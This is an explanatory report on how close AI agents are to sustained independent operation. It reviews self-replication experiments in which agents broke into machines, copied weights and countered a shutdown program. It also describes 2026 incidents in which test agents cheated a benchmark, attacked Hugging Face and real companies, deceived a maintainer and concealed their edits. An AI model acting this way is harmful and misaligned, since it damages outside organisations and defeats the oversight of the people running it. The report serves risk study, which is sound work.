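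*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the experiment, in which a program kept shutting down copies of the agent's service. The agent was told only to keep the service available. To succeed, it had to notice the losses, decide to counter them, launch a new copy, and finally set up a separate group of copies that the program would leave alone.

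Of the 21 model variants, 18 completed the first two steps every time, but 14 never completed the last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, 70%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40%. A common mistake was to keep adding copies to the group that the program was shrinking. Some agents launched far more copies than they needed, which would make them easier to spot in a real network.

This is one of the few tests in which anything works against the agent, but the opponent is a program that repeats the same action, which is much weaker than a security team. The agents also had authority over the computers they used, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

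Air and colleagues required the agent to break into the target machine before copying anything. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, success among Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 16% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had only 36 counted runs each, but their 95% ranges, roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%, are too far apart for chance to explain the rise.

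Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so in these runs they installed a copy of a Qwen model. The 81% therefore shows that they could spread an open-weight model, but not that Opus 4.6 could get out of Anthropic's data centres and survive.

The Qwen models' success rates at copying themselves ranged from 0% to 33%. In one demonstration, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) spread from a machine in Canada to the United States, Finland and India, with each copy producing the next. This took 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction at the start, and the researchers then stopped it. Success was much less common in repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, at 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, about one start in a thousand would produce all three copies if each step were tried only once.

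The conditions were easy. Every target had one deliberate, fairly simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the instructions named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues did not test the search for suitable machines, which they think would be the main difficulty outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have powerful enough graphics processors and can also be broken into.

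Anthropic's researchers have studied whether an agent could copy itself without a datacenter. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models of up to 30 billion parameters can perform many of the steps needed to spread across cheap household devices, but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified version of the whole process. It reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, though it ran slowly.

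In another test, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. Their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Agents that pass on what they learn could therefore become more capable as they spread, even if nobody releases a better model.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The machines required no password, the researchers' own software launched the agents, and the agents had instructions to spread. He is right that the network test did not measure whether agents can break into machines. Air and colleagues did test breaking in, but on weak targets and with powerful servers, so neither experiment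 showed whether agents can break in without such servers.

AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies while these scores were rising. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 to a checkpoint that doesn't by itself require stricter safeguards, then dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

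### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each test gave the agent at the start and what it counted as success.

| Test | What the agent started with | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, models up to summer 2025 | A separate, simplified task for each skill | Completing the task | Over 60% across 11 evaluations |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Direct access to the target machine | A working copy | 70% |
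| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Authority over a group of computers | A separate set of copies, safe from the shutdown program | 70% |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | The name of a weakly protected machine | A copy that answers requests | 81% with another model's weights, 33% with the agent's own |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | A network that required no password | A working model on all eight machines | Four of five trials |

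None of the tests of whole runs required the agent to earn or pay for anything.

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system uncontrollable. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

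For replication, the reviewers assessed only the studies by Pan and by Black. They rated both studies reasonable on the first question and advised caution on the other two. They judged Pan's results to be evidence for the ability and Black's to be evidence against it. Under their rules, weak evidence in both directions makes a property "speculative", so replication received that rating. Six of the other seven properties received the higher rating of "weakly plausible".

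The two studies conflict less than this label suggests. Pan's agents only had to copy themselves on a machine they could already use, while Black's tests covered nearly everything an agent would need, including getting the weights and keeping access to computing power, so a model can do well on Pan's test and fall short on Black's. Uuk and colleagues themselves describe the studies as complementary, with Pan testing depth and Black testing breadth.

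The rating is also out of date. The reviewers stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and the models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Including the results of Air and colleagues might have changed the rating to "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that agents can replicate.

Better evidence may be hard to get, because the most realistic test would be releasing a replicating agent onto the internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues conclude that there may be a limit to how strong the evidence can get before an agent replicates in the real world. A lack of conclusive laboratory proof in 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence that agents still lacked the ability.

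The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, reached a firmer conclusion. It found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models could not reliably complete key steps in replication, such as passing identity checks, and agents failed on longer tasks and adapted badly to unexpected obstacles. The report described a large gap between the laboratory demonstrations and being able to keep running despite attempts to shut them down.

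That verdict appeared in February 2026, alongside a chart of replication skills that shows only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It predates GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't reflect the results for Opus 4.6, which came out the same month. Its assessment of copying no longer describes the best models, but its assessment of persistence has held up better because none of the later experiments pitted an agent against human defenders.

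### How the steps multiply

If surviving alone takes six independent steps and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. With a 90% chance at each step, it is 53%. If an agent with a 60% chance per try gets up to three tries at each step, its chance of completing any one step is 93.6% (1 − 0.4³), and its chance of completing all six is about 67%.

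| Chance at each step | All six, one try each | All six, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 45% |
| 60% | 5% | 67% |
| 70% | 12% | 85% |
| 80% | 26% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 99% |

The best models of summer 2025 averaged roughly 60% on RepliBench's separate tests. An agent with that score could have almost any level of overall ability. Much depends on whether it can recover from a failure.

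Independence is a poor assumption, however, and failures with a shared cause can raise or lower the chance of success. If one weakness, such as losing track of a long job, decides the outcome of all six steps, the agent will usually pass all of them or fail all of them. If it always did one or the other, its chance of completing the sequence would be 60% rather than 5%.

Second and third tries also help less when failures share a cause. Suppose an agent still has a 60% chance overall of completing each of six steps on its first try, but each step has a 30% chance of posing an obstacle it can't overcome however often it tries. Three tries then raise its chance of success at each step only to about 70%, and its chance of completing all six to about 12%, far below the 67% it would have if the tries were independent. This seems to matter in practice, since repeated runs of one model on one task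 usually end the same way in METR's data.

In a laboratory an agent can fail twice and carry on, but in the real world a failed break-in or a rejected payment may alert somebody. If each failed try has a 20% chance of getting the agent caught and shut down, the 67% falls to 39%. If that chance is 50%, the 67% falls to 17%. The risk of detection also continues for as long as the agent runs. A copy with a 5% chance of removal each week would have about a 26% chance of lasting six months.

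The Claude results show how gains at single steps combine. All three models almost always found the target, broke in and located the weights, so the differences came from the last three steps. Each percentage below is the share of runs that completed a step among those that had completed the previous one, so multiplying the percentages gives the overall success rate even if the failures share a cause.

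| Model | Copied the weights | Started the software | New copy answered | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 23% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 23% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |

Opus 4.5 was far better than Opus 4 at copying the weights and starting the software, but its overall score was low because most of its copies never answered. (The 50% for Opus 4 at that step comes from only four runs.) Opus 4.6 largely fixed this last problem, and the overall score rose fivefold in three months. The final column alone makes the progress look sudden, although much of it had happened one model earlier.

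A self-copying agent keeps spreading only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If each copy has time for ten attempts, a 6% success rate produces an average of 0.6 new copies, and the agent eventually dies out. A 16% rate produces 1.6, which is enough for it to spread, and an 81% rate produces about eight. An increase of a few percentage points around 10% may therefore determine whether the agent dies out or spreads.

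Ten attempts might be too many or too few. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 industry report that the median company took ten days to detect an intrusion. An agent would have time for hundreds of attempts if suitable machines were easy to find, and for almost none if they were rare. The work on small models matters because household devices are far more numerous than servers with powerful processors, but a replicator on such devices would be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to double over days rather than hours.

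A forecast for sustained independent operation should therefore focus on the agent's weakest step rather than its average score. For copying, the weakest step improved from 23% to 85% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The weakest step now is probably continuing to run for months while people are looking for the agent. These experiments provide no series of scores for that step, so they can't be used to project a date.

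## How agents perform in real work, and how far people leave them alone

Benchmark tasks have to be clear enough to score, and that alone makes them easier than most paid work. Clients leave things out of their instructions, files are disorganized, and nobody can say exactly what "good enough" means until they see the result. If agents do much worse under such conditions, dates projected from METR's trend are too early, at least for dangerous autonomy that involves coping with them for months.

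### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers had already done for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. Import AI (2026) lists architecture, computer-aided design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications among the kinds of work. The agent must deliver a finished product for each project, which human judges compare with a professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

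When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (The Decoder and Import AI give 16.1%), about double Opus 4.8's score. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5.2 running at high effort. The same announcement gave roughly 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so only one model has made the latest jump.

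Some of the rise comes from improvements the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models for its July tests, so the rise overstates how fast the models themselves improved. This matters less for judging danger, because anyone who wants to misuse an agent can use the better software too.

The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 in October 2025 to 1 to 1.4 a year later, a 27-fold increase. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would match professionals on 90% of the projects by late summer 2027. This projection is rough, because the remaining projects may be harder in ways that a smooth curve doesn't capture. The index covers a lot of work outside programming, so the steep rise is evidence that agents are improving at more than code.

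It is weaker evidence of how well an agent would manage on its own. No customer changes their mind halfway through, and a bad result has no consequences for the agent. An agent trying to support itself through freelance work would also need to find clients, keep them and get paid.

### Work at a research institute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

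Work that scores 65% still fails, because someone has to find and fix the rest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their text so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None met the standard for an employee, although the two newest were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

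Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered, so "none" makes agents look less capable than they are. It had already dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Agents will therefore keep failing tasks in the collection for as long as any hard ones are left.

Other observers describe the same unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School and used Fable 5.2 before its release, considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a standard that leaves out most actual jobs (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged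 AGI*, 2026). He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are probably also harder to catch, because a supervisor will notice a program that crashes sooner than a plausible finding from a badly configured experiment.

### What OpenAI and Google see in-house

AI companies can learn more about how agents handle untidy work than any benchmark can show, because their own researchers give agents real jobs all day. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

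OpenAI followed this in November with a second report under the same title, which estimated how often agents finished a job with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the figures don't measure the agents' ability alone.

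Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, compared with every seven months in METR's long-run trend and every 3.6 months in its latest. But these horizons are much shorter than METR's, since the best public models can do tasks of about 40 hours on METR's scale.

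The same fit shows slower growth in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which would be a doubling only every year and a half. The exact numbers deserve little trust because there are only two data points and 16 minutes is far below either band. Still, it is plausible that agents got much better at jobs they used to fail while remaining unreliable on jobs they could usually do.

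*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, also finds that agents have not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where agents have taken over some parts of the process.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues from these in-house figures that the usual projections are badly wrong. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated METR horizon and compares that with the horizon the company observed for its own staff's work. At 80% success, the METR estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

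Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 and 177, by comparing the in-house figures with an estimated 26.7 hours for the overall frontier on 1 September. These imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The smaller ratios are the fairer test because they compare each company's figure with its own model. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than projected.

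The two sides of the comparison differ in several ways besides how tidy the work is. One side is a time converted from another index rather than measured directly. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with two others: that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the jobs that researchers hand over can't be done as stated, perhaps because the data is missing or the idea is wrong. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest, or odds of 16 to 1 rather than 4 to 1. With the slope METR found for GPT-5, this alone makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter. If 20% of the jobs were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%.

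METR's and OpenAI's time estimates may also not be comparable. METR's contractors are new to each project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are presumably based on someone who knows the company's code. When METR gave contractors problems from its own code in 2025, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that counts as half an hour at OpenAI might therefore count as several hours on METR's scale.

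Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data, where tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for an AI. Horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall within that range. If in-house work has a similar flat stretch, a slightly better agent's horizon could jump from 12 minutes to 30, which would lower the ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 13.

OpenAI's figures also differ in that they count a task as a success only if nobody intervened. A researcher may step in because it is quicker, even though the agent would have finished the task alone. Correcting for this would shrink the ratio, if it were possible. On the other hand, researchers presumably avoid giving agents jobs they expect to go badly, which makes the in-house success rates look too high.

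Anthropic has published no comparable success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon. Still, the rise suggests that the in-house use of agents is changing quickly at the company with the top-ranked model.

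The gap between benchmarks and real work is probably genuine but smaller than 33-fold. Measurement error in METR's human times can't explain the whole gap, since ErnestScribbler found that even a large systematic error would shift the horizons only 2.3-fold. Impossible tasks and unfamiliar code could explain much more of it, but nobody has measured how much.

### What the gap does to the dates

Even if Naam's ratio is taken at face value, its effect on a forecast is limited, because horizons grow exponentially. A 33-fold discount costs 5.0 doublings and a 41-fold discount costs 5.4. Adding the smaller number to the earlier extrapolation, which started from a 40-hour horizon in late November 2026, gives these dates:

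| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 7.1 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| Working month, 80% | 9.6 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Working year, 50% | 10.7 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Working year, 80% | 13.1 | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2034 |

All eight dates fell before December 2031 until the discount was applied. The discount moves three of the four dates in the slower column to December 2031 or later, while every date in the faster column still falls before then. The forecast has also lost its margin for error, because reaching a year-long task at 50% by that date now requires the doubling time to stay below about five and a half months.

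The dates in the 50% rows may be slightly too late, because Naam calculated his ratio at 80%. OpenAI's October figures suggest a gap of about 18-fold at 50%, which would make those dates three to six months earlier. At the slower pace, the date for a year-long task would still fall after the deadline.

The table also assumes that the gap stays the same size. OpenAI's own figures provide a weak check on that assumption. If its in-house 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working year in late 2030, but the 80% horizon won't get there until the 2040s if it keeps doubling every year and a half. A forecast for real work therefore depends more on whether the 80% horizon catches up with the 50% horizon than on how long the 50% horizon is today.

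Agents have already taken unauthorised actions, so the discount does not postpone that risk. It matters much more for sustained independent operation, which requires an agent to work reliably for months in conditions that nobody has simplified for it.

### Running a shop

Running a small business comes closer to acting autonomously in the real world than any freelance project does. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in businesses, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, and staff talked it into discounts. At one point it wrote to people as though it were a human who could deliver their orders in person.

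In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers largely stopped losing money. Staff could still talk the agent into foolish arrangements. All these models are at least a year old, so the trials are a poor guide to how well Fable 5.2 would run a shop.

They are useful because the customers pushed back, haggled and played tricks, which doesn't happen in METR's tasks or the Remote Labor Index. An agent hiding on rented servers would deal with people who had a much stronger motive to trick it than an office worker wanting a discount. Developers train their models to be helpful, which is a weakness in that situation. Someone who deliberately builds an agent to survive could try to train out that helpfulness, so this is an obstacle mainly for agents that get loose by accident.

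### How long agents run, and who is watching

People already leave agents to work alone, even though the agents are not yet reliable. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The Rundown AI gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in the November report. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

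Those 5.7 workdays come to almost 46 hours. A researcher who only watched agents all day would have about ten minutes for each hour they ran. Most of what the agents do must therefore go unwatched, at least by the person who started them.

In February 2026, Anthropic studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which works only while they are paying attention and the trouble is visible.

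Another report, Anthropic (2026), expanded the company's economic research to track how much autonomy people give Claude. It measures this by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, so the result depends on how accurately Claude assesses its own conversations.

How long an agent runs unattended is a poor measure of its autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating an ordinary computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Judged by unattended time alone, the newer model would look like a step backwards, even though it scored higher.

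OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, fill in online forms, draft emails, and install and test software on a user's machine. In normal use, the company says, it adds an automatic review of the agent's actions and a policy on asking for confirmation. It left both out when comparing the model's safety with that of other models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can run it without such safeguards permanently.

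### Why unreliable agents still get wide permissions

Researchers rely heavily on agents that fail more than half the time on jobs of two to four hours, because delegating can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the person has to do the task themselves. With a success rate of s, delegating takes an average of 1 + 4 × (1 − s) hours of the person's time, so it saves time whenever s is above 25%. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents, even though researchers also complained about "AI slop".

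If checking takes three hours instead of one, the agent has to succeed 75% of the time. If checking takes one hour but each failure takes 40 hours to repair, it has to succeed 93% of the time. This is why unreliability slows delegation most in places such as hospitals, banks and power grids, where errors do serious damage or are hard to notice, and hardly slows it in software research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time.

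Even a very low success rate is worthwhile for someone who uses an agent against other people, because the victims bear the damage and nobody needs to check the work. An agent may be far too unreliable for a bank to use but reliable enough for a criminal to use against that bank, so ordinary employers' caution is a misleading guide to how soon agents could do harm.

Honest users can also get into trouble as agents improve. For example, an agent that makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks does no lasting harm if it can change only a copy of a company's database. If its successor makes such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the company may come to trust it, give it access to the live database and stop checking its work. At 100 tasks a day, the new agent would then damage the live database about once every 100 days. The company would be worse off with an agent that is ten times as reliable,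 only because it gave that agent more access and stopped checking it.

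## Incidents in which agents acted beyond their orders

Wide permissions are risky even when nobody means to grant them. Several times in 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests reached the real internet, in most cases without their operators' knowledge, and attacked real organisations or people. Reports of such incidents can show what agents are able to do but not how often they do it, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed or unpublished. In a forecast, the reports are most useful for showing which of the five thresholds agents have already crossed and what kept them from going further.

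### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI resumed a series of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. To measure their full ability, it left out safeguards used in its public products. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

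Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

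Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. This grew into a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary under the same title that the agents needed only four hours to develop a way of cheating on any task in the benchmark. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks, and the attack that followed gained them nothing.

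On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one server, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

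The attack ended in stages. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it didn't know whose system it was. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert that day. It connected the tests to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

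The break-in at Hugging Face therefore lasted about three days, and the unauthorised activity around it lasted eleven. The behaviour had begun earlier, with agents leaving each other notes from 12 May and reaching the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using an earlier message board and advised that the test could continue. So the agents were not stopped sooner partly because people did not understand what they had already seen.

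### What kept the agents from lasting longer

This incident crossed the thresholds of unauthorised action and short-lived independent operation. It fell well short of sustained independent operation because the agents' models ran on OpenAI's processors throughout, at OpenAI's expense, and the agents stopped when OpenAI's test runs ended. The agents did take over a machine that somebody else was renting from a cloud company and used it to launch attacks, but their models did not run on it.

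Experiments on self-replication have not yet tested agents against human defenders, so the agents' reaction when Hugging Face cut them off is of some interest. Among the few examples METR quotes or paraphrases, one agent blamed the errors on an overloaded service and waited for it to recover, and another reported to the message board that a credential no longer worked. Neither response would have helped an agent survive a determined effort to remove it. But these agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive, and agents in the same group went on to break into OpenAI's systems for another six days.

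The message board gave the group a kind of memory that outlasted its members. The agent that started the board had little budget left, so it handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. An agent's limited lifespan is therefore less of an obstacle to a long project than it seems. Still, activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped, even though the board and all its contents remained.

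METR's account of the agents' motives deserves less confidence than its figures for what the agents reached. Its investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. They had no access to the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

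### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents this search found. In August, Anthropic found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. All four took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

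- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
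- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic knew the tests were running but did not learn until weeks or months later that the agents had left them. By the standard applied to the Hugging Face case, this also counts as short-lived independent operation, though a weaker form, because each agent worked alone and none took steps to keep running after its test ended.

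Mythos 5 also failed to get money, which an independent agent would need. It looked for funds, including cryptocurrency, to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. It found none and eventually used a free email service. One run is weak evidence, but an agent that can't get enough money for a phone number probably can't rent a server either.

Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error. According to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model changed that company's internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google learned of this at the end of July but felt that it did not have to tell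 the public (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). It confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Both models clearly acted without authorisation, but there is no sign that either did anything more serious.

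Irregular ran the tests in all these cases, and one contractor's mistake may explain most of them, so they are poor evidence of how often isolation fails elsewhere. They are better evidence of how the agents behave, because models from three separate developers attacked real systems once they could reach them.

Even so, nobody has published how many agents had the same open connection and didn't misuse it. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The search covered every run that might have reached the internet, and many of those presumably couldn't, so this figure isn't the chance that an agent with an open connection will misuse it.

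### The British case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

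A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's figures are the closest to a rate in any of these reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). With so few runs, the 95% range for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%. Even this range is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and public messages that an earlier agent had left behind.

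The conditions were also unusual. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible to solve within bounds. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The table shows how far each incident went. The British case counts as short-lived independent operation because agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed.

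| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When it became public | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 19 July | 16 and 21 July | Short-lived independent operation |
| Anthropic's four incidents | From January | 30 July and 9 September | Short-lived independent operation |
| Google's three break-ins | May | September | Unauthorised action |
| Meta's break-in | By early August | 5 August | Unauthorised action |
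| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 4 August | Short-lived independent operation |

The incidents were spread over at least seven months, but they were disclosed so close together that they looked like a sudden outbreak. OpenAI revealed two more on the same day as AISI, and in one of them a model broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Companies found several of the incidents only because the Hugging Face case had prompted them to look. The number of disclosures per month therefore doesn't measure how fast the danger is growing.

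### METR's assessment of four companies

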